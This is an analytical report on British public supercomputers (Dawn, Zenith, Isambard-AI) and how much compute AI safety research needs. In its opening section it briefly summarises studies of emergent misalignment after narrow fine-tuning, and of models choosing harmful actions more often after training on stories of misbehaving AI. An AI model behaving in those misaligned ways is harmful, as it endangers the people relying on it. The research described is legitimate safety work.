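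Smaller models need far less computing time. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested whether compressing models makes them less safe, using a laptop and one rented GPU for a total of about 150 GPU hours. The tests on open models in *Who Else Is In?* took about 120 GPU hours. By contrast, *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a money-laundering benchmark rather than a safety study, reports about 1,320 GPU hours for a model with 397 billion parameters, or eight GPUs running for about a week.

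Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings by reading or altering the numbers that pass through it as it runs. Ordinary API access does not allow this, so they need the weights. The work can require little compute if others have already built the tools. *Circuit Insights* (2025) puts the compute needed to analyse 1,000 features, the patterns that a model has learned to detect, at 13 to 25 GPU hours. One common tool is a transcoder, which imitates a layer of the model in a form that is easier to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training one for a single layer of a small model took about three hours, but trying out different settings took about 300.

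Larger models take more computing power to study. For *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted concepts in the internal activity of models with up to 72 billion parameters and checked whether the models could detect them. The project used about 600 GPU hours, only a fifth of them on the experiments they reported. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way of training models whose workings people can follow, but concludes that fully interpreting a frontier model this way would be infeasible.

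Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small, specialised set of examples, can be very cheap. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), on teaching models to recognise unsafe prompts, reports 109 GPU hours and a total cost of $88.60. Repeated runs take more computing time. A typical run for *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) took about six GPU hours, but one round of extra experiments took roughly 4,200.

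Companies decide which of their closed models outsiders may fine-tune. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is about how fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. The researchers used GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune. They trained two open-weight models directly.

Model size matters for this effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both in families with more than 200 billion parameters. A team that could work only with small models might have concluded that the problem was rare. Adjusting every weight of a 200-billion-parameter model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 23 H200s. Methods that use less memory train a small add-on and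 leave the original weights unchanged, but those weights would still fill three H200s at two bytes each.

Some questions about training data require training a model from scratch, because the researcher has to control all the text it is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. They compared four language models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the amount and tone of the text about AI in their training data. In invented scenarios, the baseline model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding stories of well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%, and adding stories of misbehaving AI raised it to 51%.

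Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, or 2.3 × 10²² operations for 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. Over 20,000 GPU hours, that is about 316 trillion operations per second on each GPU, a third of the advertised maximum for an Nvidia H100 and an ordinary rate for a training run. Tice and colleagues reused one earlier model, so their main comparison needed about 60,000 new GPU hours.

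They also found that changing the data only in the last tenth of training brought most of the benefit, so a follow-up study could avoid most of that computing by starting from an existing model, and use perhaps 2,000 GPU hours. Image models can take even less computing to train. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe pictures in the training data affect what a model draws, used about 2,600 GPU hours for 21 training runs.

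All these figures are biased in the same way, because they record the computing power researchers could get, and people without large machines choose questions that do not require them. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the reward models that companies use to steer chatbots during training, acknowledges that limited compute kept its models small. Still, the figures agree with what Davies and Vipra heard in their interviews, that most researchers need a small cluster for development work rather than thousands of chips at once. The need for a very large machine is clearest in training models from scratch and in work that changes or looks inside the biggest open models.

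### Objections and replies

Testing the most advanced models depends more on the companies' cooperation than on public chips. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute mainly evaluates models at the frontier and adds open ones where relevant. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. Only the company that runs such a model can arrange that, regardless of how many GPUs the tester has.

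Defenders of public compute can reply that open-weight models are now good enough to stand in for closed ones. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general benchmarks, but it was a poorer substitute in the area that worried the testers. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The same assessment also supports the case for public chips, because UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests given the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They published their results four days before the developer was due to release the weights. With the weights and a few dozen H200s, they could have hosted the model themselves.

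Access to foreign technology may also be unreliable. University of Oxford researchers told Parliament that Britain did not control enough of the computing infrastructure on its soil, according to the university's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). A public supercomputer would reduce that weakness, although its chips come from American companies. It would not help if the owner of a closed model withdrew access.

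Public machines are large enough for some safety research, despite the objection that they are too small to matter. Isambard-AI has about a twentieth of the 100,000 chips that Anthropic had suggested for public researchers in the United States, which would be too few if safety researchers had to train their own frontier models. But the whole machine could in principle supply the 20,000 GPU hours for one of Tice and colleagues' models in under four hours. Results from a model of that size may not hold for one a hundred times larger, and the findings on emergent misalignment are a reason for doubt.

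Heim and Anderljung's question about money remains a good one. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open models safer, used 128 H100s under a $476,000 compute contract, which a grant could have paid for. A public machine may still be cheaper if it stays busy. Spread over five years, Isambard-AI's £225 million grant comes to about 94p per GPU hour if every chip works constantly, or £1.26 with the extra £75 million for running costs that TechFinitive reported. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* paid $0.77 an hour for a much less powerful card. But if Isambard-AI were only half used, each hour used would cost twice as much.

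The same chips can also make AI more capable, and more people want them for that than for safety research. In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups had asked for more than 67 million GPU hours on the AIRR in three months, some of them to build frontier models. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million in a year. DSIT now describes the AIRR as crucial for "the acceleration of AI innovation" and for economic growth. It is hard to argue both that the AIRR is too small to matter and that it will noticeably speed up progress at the global frontier. The more practical danger is that safety researchers will lose computing time to other users.

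The UK government responded in a policy paper by guaranteeing dedicated compute to AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. This protects AISI's own work, but not necessarily that of safety researchers elsewhere. Davies and Vipra would attach conditions to public compute, such as publishing results, sharing trained models and carrying out safety tests, though they warn that strict conditions could deter valuable research. Their approach is close to the tiered access that GovAI proposed in 2022.

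Skilled staff may be scarcer than chips. CSET's survey suggested this for AI research in general, and Davies and Vipra heard of a particular shortage of people who can connect large numbers of GPUs and write software that uses them efficiently. Many governments rely on hardware suppliers to teach these skills, which gives the suppliers influence over those governments. The Taskforce's experience supports only in part the usual reply that good machines attract good people. According to DSIT, the Taskforce had tripled the capacity of its research team by the end of October 2023, when Isambard-AI was still being built, though its chair still wanted the machine for larger experiments.

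## Dawn, the Cambridge machine

Dawn was the first AIRR machine to go into service. It is in the University of Cambridge's West Cambridge data centre, where the university's Research Computing Services run it through the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab. In November 2023 DSIT promised that Dawn would have more than 1,000 Intel chips running within two months. Cambridge had the chips in place by then, but the machine opened later.

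### Design and partners

Dawn consists of 256 Dell servers. According to Intel's launch announcement (2023), each server has two conventional processors and four Intel Data Center GPU Max accelerators, for a total of 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the four in one server could hold the 350-gigabyte language model BLOOM.

Liquid carries heat away from plates attached directly to the hottest components. DCD puts the data centre's power usage effectiveness at 1.14, which means cooling and other overheads add 14% to the electricity the computers use. Scientific OpenStack, the layer built with StackHPC, also gives Dawn's users access to Cambridge's other computers, including many Nvidia GPUs.

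The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the public body that leads British research on fusion power, helped design the machine. Intel and Dell also contributed money. DCD reports that they offered to pay for the whole first phase. Paul Calleja, Dawn's director, said only that Intel had "invested significantly", and Intel mentioned additional investment from UKRI. If the suppliers paid most of the cost, that is another reason to think the £75 million ITPro reported was largely for a second phase.

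### Opening to users

Intel said the partners went from concept to a first benchmark in under six months and installed the hardware in less than four weeks. On 2 November 2023 the company called Dawn "operational today", though Duckett reported the same week that it would be fully operational by the end of the year.

Dawn officially launched in February 2024, a month or two after DSIT's deadline. By then researchers in Cambridge and elsewhere were already trying it out. The minister Kanishka Narayan later told Parliament that it was still not fully operational that July. DSIT therefore delivered the hardware on time, but the full service was at least six months late.

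Even so, this was quick for a public computing project. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation for the government by the consultancy London Economics. The consultants called the speed of setting up the AIRR's first two machines "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes. Dawn had the advantage of an existing building whose racks already had water cooling.

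The second phase, ten times as powerful, was planned for 2024 but did not arrive on schedule. In Intel's November 2023 announcement, Calleja had qualified the plan with "if taken forward". A few months later, DCD treated the second phase as settled and wrote that the government had promised £500 million for it, although Hunt had announced that sum for computing more widely. In January 2026, the AIRR consisted only of Dawn and Isambard-AI.

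### Speed and ranking

Dawn's measured speed on the 64-bit TOP500 test is 19.46 petaflops. TOP500's page on the machine, *Dawn*, shows the same result on every list from November 2023 to November 2025, while Dawn's position fell from 40th to 92nd. Intel had given Dawn's first position as 41st. Dawn is 111th on the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), and Salmon reports that it was 117th in November.

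| TOP500 list | Dawn's position |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 40 |
| June 2024 | 51 |
| November 2024 | 65 |
| June 2025 | 82 |
| November 2025 | 92 |
| June 2026 | 111 |
| November 2026 | 117 |

Dawn fell in the rankings because other owners kept installing faster machines. Its position on a 64-bit test is also a poor guide to its AI performance. In June 2026, ARCHER2, which has no GPUs, still ranked four places above Dawn.

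That is why DCD called Dawn's billing as Britain's fastest AI supercomputer "dubious". According to a footnote in Intel's announcement, the Cambridge lab based the title on a comparison of Dawn's theoretical peak 16-bit performance with the machines on the June 2023 TOP500 list. A machine full of GPUs would easily beat ARCHER2 on that measure. The title was therefore reasonable in November 2023, but it rested on the operator's own calculation rather than a test of AI work.

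### Working without Nvidia

Most AI researchers write their programs with a toolkit such as PyTorch, which relies on the chip maker's software, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Intel's oneAPI, for the heavy arithmetic. A program that uses only PyTorch's standard operations can move from Nvidia to Intel chips with fairly small changes, such as changing the device name. Moving is harder if the program, or any package it uses, contains routines written directly in CUDA, because someone has to translate them. Many AI packages contain such routines.

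Calleja told DCD that he accepted that trouble because he objected to Nvidia's proprietary tools, which make it hard for customers to leave, and because he wanted Britain to have more than one supplier for the sake of price, delivery times and security. His rule was to spend two-thirds of the hardware budget on the market leader and one-third on building up alternatives. Dawn had about 16% of the original AIRR's chips, so by that measure the country put a smaller share into alternatives than he recommended.

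Calleja argued that code written with oneAPI can run on Intel, Nvidia and AMD chips. Large scientific programs last for about 30 years and hardware for about four, so a research group that ties its code to one maker may have to rewrite it several times. He conceded that Intel had fewer large users and that Nvidia had a ten-year head start. Calleja had chosen the chips himself, and a doctoral student with three months of computing time and a program that relied heavily on Nvidia's CUDA might have seen the choice differently.

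Dawn's TOP500 result, 36% of its theoretical peak, suggests that the hardware was hard to use fully. Aurora, a much larger American machine with Intel GPUs of the same family, reached 51%, and ARCHER2 reached 76%. Cambridge ran the test within weeks of installation, so haste may explain part of the shortfall, but the figure on the list never improved. AI programs may not have run equally far below their potential, because they use different circuits and software.

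Cambridge chose AMD, another American chipmaker, for its next AIRR machine, Zenith. PyTorch code is easier to move to Zenith because PyTorch treats AMD's GPUs as if they were Nvidia's, down to the device name "cuda", and the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* says that such code written for Nvidia chips "generally runs unchanged". For other GPU programs, however, the guide calls AMD's own compilers essential. It directs users to AMD's software, ROCm, rather than oneAPI, so the cross-platform tools that Calleja expected to win have not become standard even in his own centre.

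According to the guide, torchrun, the usual PyTorch command for starting a training run, works on Zenith only within a single server of eight GPUs, because communication between servers fails. Users who need more GPUs have to start their jobs another way. The fault may lie in how Cambridge has set up the network rather than in AMD's chips, but this sort of problem can take a researcher days to work around, and it affects the large jobs for which people need a supercomputer.

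### What researchers used it for

Fusion research was among Dawn's first uses. UKAEA and the university set out to build a digital twin of STEP, a planned prototype fusion power plant. The twin is a computer model detailed enough for engineers to test the design before anyone builds it. By 2035, STEP is due to produce a "burning plasma", in which the fusion reactions largely keep the fuel hot, and by 2040 it is due to generate more electricity than it consumes.

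This kind of work suits a machine that is stronger at AI than at conventional simulation. Calleja argued that scientists no longer had to solve every large problem by brute force, because they could train an AI model to stand in for the simulation. Typically, they run the slow simulation a limited number of times, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to estimate the outcome for other designs quickly. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the training examples, so engineers still need the full simulation to check the designs they care about.

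The launch announcement also named healthcare, climate modelling, engineering, cosmology and high-energy physics. Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's *AI for Research* lists clean energy, personalised medicine and climate. By January 2026 Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). One group was developing AI tools to find the parts of a tumour that a personalised vaccine should teach the immune system to attack, and others were studying environmental change. The project count is a weak measure of use because a project may run for anything from an afternoon to months.

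Safety was marginal in the plans for Dawn from the start. Intel mentioned it once in its announcement, in a sentence saying that the AIRR as a whole would support work on the "potential and safe use" of AI. Duckett reported that the government's safety researchers would have access to both Dawn and Isambard-AI. But when Calleja talked to DCD about the government as a user, he spoke of helping Whitehall departments become more efficient.

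### The 2026 upgrade

On 26 January 2026 DSIT announced £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity in Cambridge sixfold, using AMD's MI355X GPUs. The new chips would be available "as early as Spring 2026". The resulting machine, Zenith, is better described as a second supercomputer, since it has its own login computers and job queue, and TOP500 lists it separately. DSIT had presented it as an upgrade to Dawn, and Dell spoke of fitting its servers into the existing machine.

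Zenith is running, though it reached users later than DSIT had hoped. James Frith, the minister for digital government, attended its official launch in June. There, Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute described how his team was using it to retrain IceNet, an AI system that forecasts Arctic sea ice, according to the University of Cambridge's *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer*. So a few teams had access by early summer. Cambridge says its early access service started in August, and still describes Zenith as newly launched in its user guide.

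The sixfold claim is hard to confirm because DSIT did not say what it was counting. The new machine ranked 68th on the June 2026 TOP500 list, with 34.77 petaflops on the 64-bit test. That speed is 1.8 times Dawn's, and the two machines together have 2.8 times the speed of Dawn alone.

AI performance is the fairer measure, and the TOP500 entry is detailed enough to estimate it roughly. The entry lists 156,672 cores, including the 256 small computing units inside each AMD GPU. A Zenith server has 128 processor cores and eight GPUs, or 2,176 cores counted this way, so Cambridge ran the TOP500 test on 72 servers with 576 GPUs. The same method gives 258 servers for Dawn, very close to the real number.

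According to their manufacturers, an MI355X can do about 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits and one of Dawn's GPUs about 0.83. Zenith would then have 1.7 times Dawn's 16-bit performance. The MI355X runs four times faster at 4 bits, and comparing that speed with Dawn's 16-bit speed gives a factor of 6.8. DSIT may have compared them this way, much as UKRI mixed 8-bit and 16-bit results to reach its thirty-fold figure in 2023. Alternatively, Zenith may have more chips than Cambridge used for the test.

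In the trade press, Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems* (2026) added to the confusion by describing the machines in 67th and 68th place as two parts of Zenith. TOP500 identifies the 67th-place machine as Sunrise, at Culham in Oxfordshire, with exactly the same measured speed. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reports that the government put £45 million into Sunrise and that only fusion researchers will use it. Sunrise therefore adds no computing capacity for other AIRR users.

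Zenith's clearest improvement on Dawn for researchers examining large open-weight models is its memory. Each GPU has 288 gibibytes, or about 309 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro would fit on six of these chips, within one server, instead of twelve H200s. Kimi K3's weights would need ten instead of twenty. Running either model would take more memory, but a safety team could now study either on two or three servers, provided its tools worked on AMD chips.

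Ministers made a different case. Narayan, by then the minister for AI, said in January that a lack of computing power had held back researchers and start-ups, and that the investment would help them "compete with the biggest players". DSIT promised earlier diagnosis of disease, shorter waiting times for public services and better preparation for extreme weather. In June Frith spoke about discoveries in health, clean energy and the environment, and about Britain's position as a leader in AI innovation. Neither minister mentioned research on the safety of advanced AI, which DSIT had put first in November 2023.

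London Economics only partly supports Narayan's point about shortage. According to Salmon, the firm found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied, but saw signs of strain as start-ups began to receive time through the Sovereign AI Unit. Researchers who needed a larger machine than the AIRR could offer may never have applied, so the finding does not rule out that some were held back.

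Narayan also said that using a wider range of technology would make Britain's computing more resilient. Calleja went further at the launch and called Zenith part of the country's "sovereign AI capability". Buying from Intel and AMD as well as Nvidia protects the AIRR from a single company's prices and shortages, but all three companies are American, so it offers little protection if the United States restricts exports. AMD and Dell are also backing a new Sovereign AI Innovation Lab in Cambridge. *AMD, Dell and University of Cambridge set SAIL on AI lab* (Baldock, 2026) describes it as a place to develop open AI infrastructure on AMD's hardware and software. The lab could give British researchers the skills to work without Nvidia but also make them more dependent on AMD.

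## Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine

Isambard-AI is much larger than Dawn, the other original AIRR machine, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs compared with Dawn's 1,024 Intel GPUs. It stands in a car park at the National Composites Centre, an engineering research site on the edge of Bristol, and is named after the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. The first 168 chips were working by March 2024, and the government launched the full machine in July 2025, about a year later than it had promised.

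### From 3,000 chips to 5,448

McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods of the University of Bristol described the project in *Isambard-AI*, a paper they finished in April 2024. In early July 2023 the government asked supercomputer operators which of them could house a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol was already preparing a site for Isambard 3, a smaller machine without GPUs, and knew it could get up to 5 megawatts of electricity there. In mid-July it offered to host 3,000 GPUs, the number the Ghahramani panel had recommended.

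DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August. After a few weeks of talks, it asked for the largest system that 5 megawatts could run, and on 13 September it announced that Bristol had won. HPE and Nvidia then fitted 5,448 chips within that limit. The electricity supply therefore determined the machine's size, and nobody appears to have worked out how many chips would be needed for safety research or any other field. The request for a bigger machine seems to have come about seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, which is further evidence that officials were planning to spend more than £100 million well before ministers said so.

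The Bristol team wrote on the first page of their paper that AI safety and trustworthiness research was a priority for the AIRR, and gave the coming summit as the reason. But their design criteria were speed of construction, sustainability, performance on AI work and ease of use for people accustomed to the cloud, so safety researchers would get the same general-purpose AI machine as everyone else.

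### Chips, cooling and storage

Isambard-AI is built from Nvidia's GH200 "superchips", each of which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. According to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, the processor has 72 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory, and the GPU is an H100 with 96 gigabytes of faster memory. The two exchange data at about 900 gigabytes per second. In most servers the processor and GPU are separate parts with a slower link between them, and moving data across it takes time and energy.

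The machine has 1,362 nodes, each equivalent to one server and containing four superchips. Each superchip has its own 200-gigabit-per-second connection to HPE's Slingshot network. Training jobs that span hundreds of nodes depend on these connections.

The four GPUs in a node have a total of 384 gigabytes of memory, just enough for the 350-gigabyte weights of BLOOM. The largest open-weight models need several nodes. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill 17 of these GPUs and Kimi K3 would fill 30, compared with six and ten GPUs on the newer AMD machine in Cambridge. Researchers can also put part of a model in the CPUs' memory, giving each node a total of 864 gigabytes. Two nodes could then hold DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, though the model would run more slowly.

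Space was also tight, with about 550 square metres for the computers, transformers, chillers and pumps. HPE's cabinets hold 440 superchips each, so 12 of them contain the main system's 5,280 chips. Nvidia's cabinet design at the time held 32, so the same number of chips would have needed 165 cabinets. The computer hall is only about 12 metres square, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

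Packing chips so closely makes air cooling impractical, since each cabinet can draw up to 400 kilowatts. As in Dawn, liquid cools the hot components directly. The supplied water can be as warm as 32°C, and the designers expected Bristol's weather to cool it without chillers about 98% of the time. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* reports a power usage effectiveness of about 1.06 for the finished machine. The university compares this 6% overhead with 90% to 100% for older air-cooled supercomputers, though Dawn's 14% is a fairer comparison.

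The data centre is built from factory-made modules and looks from outside like four large shipping containers joined together. It has no offices or toilets. The university estimates that building this way cut construction emissions by about 72%, but the main attraction was speed. Planning permission on the science park took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre, and HPE could make the modules while builders prepared the ground.

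The machine has two storage systems, both made entirely of flash drives. The larger holds about 20 petabytes and serves training runs, which read huge datasets and regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which a crashed run can restart. At the planned write speed of 1,980 gigabytes per second, saving a full checkpoint of roughly 2.8 terabytes, for a model the size of BLOOM, would take under two seconds. The smaller holds about 3.6 petabytes and lets administrators set separate rules for different groups of users, including those with medical or commercial data.

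### Keeping users apart

Isambard-AI users can log in through a text terminal, write a script and wait in a queue, as on a traditional supercomputer. They can also work through a web page, as people who train AI models often learned to do in the cloud. When a user opens a Jupyter notebook, a web page that runs code piece by piece, the system automatically submits the necessary job to the queue. Programs written for Nvidia GPUs generally need fewer changes than they would on Dawn, but Isambard-AI's CPUs are of the Arm type used in phones, so software compiled for Intel or AMD CPUs has to be rebuilt.

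The designers also took from the cloud the idea of dividing the machine among "tenants". A tenant is a group of users with its own nodes, its own software and an administrator who manages its members. The network hardware marks every packet of data with the number of its virtual network and blocks traffic between virtual networks. Users cannot see or change these marks. They also cannot run programs on the main storage servers, which closes off one route to other people's files.

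Users log in with their university or company account and a second proof of identity. Staff who manage the machine need an encrypted token for each kind of command, so a stolen account gives an intruder only that account's permissions. The University of Bristol team named state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies among the threats they considered.

In 2024 the team still described the separation between tenants as "soft" and planned stronger isolation. Tenants had whole nodes to themselves, and the team was still working on a safe way for several users to share one. The sensitive data they discussed came from industry and medicine. An AI company that lent a safety institute the weights of an unreleased model would presumably want at least as much protection as that data received, and perhaps a part of the machine that nobody else could use.

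### A year late, and still quick

Lorries delivered the first phase's data centre in pieces on 11 March 2024, and workers assembled it in 24 hours. On 26 March, five days before the deadline in the grant terms, the team switched on 168 superchips. In STFC's *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*, slides from late 2023, the Bristol team had rated these chips as equal to about 500 A100s for AI. That was about half as many A100s as the Ghahramani panel had found in British public machines.

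HPCwire's *UK’s Isambard-AI Supercomputer Goes Online, Ranking 2nd Greenest Globally* reported that the launch announcement for the first phase named AISI as an organisation that could use it to train generative models, with research results expected as early as May. It is less clear when researchers first got access. The designers planned early access for May or June 2024, but the university's later timeline puts the first users in late 2024. That timeline's dates may be unreliable, because it also puts the arrival of the first phase's data centre in late 2024, at least eight months after it arrived.

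The opening of the full machine was repeatedly pushed back. In September 2023 the University of Bristol expected to open it "next year", and in November DSIT promised summer 2024. The team's slides from the same month scheduled the arrival of HPE's main cabinets for July and August. By April 2024 the designers were aiming for the end of the year, and when the first phase came online, Data Center Dynamics reported that the other 5,280 chips would arrive that summer. Narayan later told Parliament, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that the machine was still under construction in July. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, which invited researchers to propose pilot projects, then gave early 2025 as the opening date.

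HPE installed the main system in early 2025, and it passed its acceptance tests mid-year. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, switched it on at a ceremony in Bristol on 17 July 2025. That day, the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* described the AIRR as "fully up and running". A few teams were already using Isambard-AI, including one at University College London that was training a model to read prostate scans. However, the University of Bristol dates general use from August.

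The machine opened about a year after the date DSIT had publicly announced. The grant terms set a later date, with research to begin in December 2024 after final acceptance, and the machine missed that date by about eight months. The delay meant that the hardware was older by the time most users had access. If the leading AI supercomputers double in performance every nine months, they become about two and a half times as fast in a year.

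London Economics had good reason to call the speed of the AIRR's set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Isambard-AI took 23 months from DSIT's first call to the launch, even though the team started without a building. The university says three to five years is typical for a supercomputer of this size.

The Ghahramani panel had heard from suppliers that an exascale machine would take about 18 months from contract to operation. The full Isambard-AI took about 20 months from November 2023, the earliest the university could have signed with HPE. This suggests that the builders, working on an empty site, were about as fast as the industry would have predicted, and that the promised date of summer 2024 was never realistic. The Bristol team had installed one cabinet in two weeks, but the main system had 12 larger ones and needed a new data centre and power supply.

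### How 200 petaflops became 21 exaflops

Official descriptions give Isambard-AI's speed as either about 200 petaflops or more than 21 exaflops. Both figures describe the same chips, although the second is about 100 times the first.

The lower figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use. TOP500 lists a measured speed of 216.5 petaflops and a theoretical maximum of 278.58, so the machine reached 78% of its maximum, compared with 36% for Dawn. TOP500 counts 72 processor cores and 132 GPU computing units for each superchip, and its total implies that Bristol used 5,040 of its 5,448 superchips for the speed test.

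The higher figure is Nvidia's advertised maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, about 3.96 petaflops per chip, multiplied by the machine's 5,448 chips. It assumes "sparsity", meaning that at least two of every four neighbouring weights in a model are zero. The chip can then skip the multiplications by zero, but Nvidia counts them as done, which doubles the advertised speed. Developers rarely train models in this form, so most training runs don't get the doubled speed.

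| Type of calculation | Petaflops per chip | Exaflops for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 | 21.6 |
| 8-bit without sparsity, or 16-bit with it | 1.98 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| 64-bit, measured on 5,040 chips | 0.043 | 0.22 |

A researcher who trains a model at 16-bit precision, still a common choice, can use at most 5.4 exaflops, a quarter of the headline figure.

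McIntosh-Smith likes to say that Isambard-AI can do in one second what everyone on Earth would do in 80 years at one calculation a second each. The government used the same comparison at the launch. Eight billion people would do about 20 billion billion calculations in that time, so the comparison uses the 8-bit figure with sparsity. At the measured 64-bit speed, one second of the machine's work would take them about ten months.

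### What it could train

No training run keeps every chip working at its maximum, because the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A job that used the whole machine at 16 bits and achieved 40% of the maximum would perform about 2.2 exaflops and complete about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Forty percent is reasonable but slightly generous. Tice and colleagues reached about a third when they trained models for their study of AI stories, a rate that would lower the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵. Training at 8 bits could nearly double the first estimate.

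A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations are enough to train a model of roughly 370 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens. Isambard-AI would take about two days to train BLOOM, which an international team trained over four months on a French public supercomputer.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the year ministers ordered Isambard-AI. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which Isambard-AI could perform in a little under four months. If the machine had opened in summer 2024, it could in principle have produced a model on the scale of GPT-4 by the end of that year, provided that Britain had the people and data and devoted the whole machine to the task. A run of 54 days would pass 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act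 presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks.

By 2026 the largest companies had far more computing power. Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column based on a visit to Bristol. If each of those chips were only as fast as one of Isambard-AI's, the site could complete about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on the same assumptions. That is 40 times as many as Isambard-AI could complete and more than 30 times the estimate for GPT-4. The figure is a guide to how much computation a company could use to train a model in 2026, not an estimate for any particular model, since companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

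A single project is unlikely to get all of Isambard-AI for 90 days, but a tenth of the machine for that time would provide 1.2 million GPU hours, enough to train nearly 60 of Tice and colleagues' models. Safety researchers could therefore run large controlled comparisons between models of about 7 billion parameters, or a few comparisons between models ten times larger. They could not reproduce the training of a current frontier model.

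### Ranking and size

The two phases have separate entries on the TOP500 list, which measured the first at 7.42 petaflops. The table's 2026 positions come from the June list by Meuer and colleagues and from Salmon in November.

| TOP500 list | First phase | Full machine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 128 | not yet installed |
| November 2024 | 155 | not yet installed |
| June 2025 | 183 | 11 |
| November 2025 | no figure | 11 |
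| June 2026 | no figure | 13 |
| November 2026 | no figure | 15 |

In its 2023 slides, the Bristol team expected Isambard-AI to rank in the top ten. It probably missed the top ten because of the delay. One of the ten machines ahead of it in June 2025, Germany's JUPITER Booster, was installed only that year, so Isambard-AI would have had one fewer machine above it if it had been finished on time.

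LineShine, in Shenzhen, and HPC7, owned by the Italian oil company Eni, had also overtaken Isambard-AI by June 2026. Weng (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that a new South Korean system then entered the ranking in 12th place with 342.6 petaflops. That system is 1.6 times as fast as Isambard-AI and uses the same Nvidia superchips and HPE design. Alps, a Swiss public machine, also uses this hardware and has about twice as many chips as Isambard-AI. ExxonMobil owns a machine of the same kind that is about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's size.

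The University of Bristol says that Isambard-AI launched in second place on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by calculations per watt, and calls it the fourth greenest in the world. The 168-chip first phase earned the second place in 2024, in a test where the team ran the chips more slowly to save power. This gave 5.67 petaflops at 82 kilowatts instead of 7.42 petaflops at 117 kilowatts. The fourth place probably belongs to the first phase too, because TOP500 lists no power consumption for the full machine.

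The main ranking may understate Isambard-AI's standing among public AI machines. LineShine, the fastest computer on the list, and Japan's Fugaku, which ranked ninth in June, have no GPUs or other accelerators. Both are excellent at 64-bit simulation, but their lead on the ranking's test does not carry over to training language models.

Isambard-AI's 15th place, however, greatly overstates its standing among the world's AI hardware, because most of the large company clusters are not on the list. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. Microsoft's Eagle, a 2023 company cluster that is on the list, is 2.6 times as fast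 as Isambard-AI on the 64-bit test.

Weng cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing power now equals that of more than 15 million H100s. Isambard-AI has 5,448 H100s, or about 0.04% of that, but it provides 1.1% of the combined speed of the machines on the TOP500 list. A government that judged its progress by that list would greatly overestimate its share of the world's AI computing power.

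McIntosh-Smith told Olson that the gap with the American companies does not trouble him, because "You can still build something that's good enough". He was talking about models that a British bank could run on its own servers. Isambard-AI's usefulness for safety research depends on whether the behaviour under study appears in models it can train or run, and it can run much larger models than it can train.

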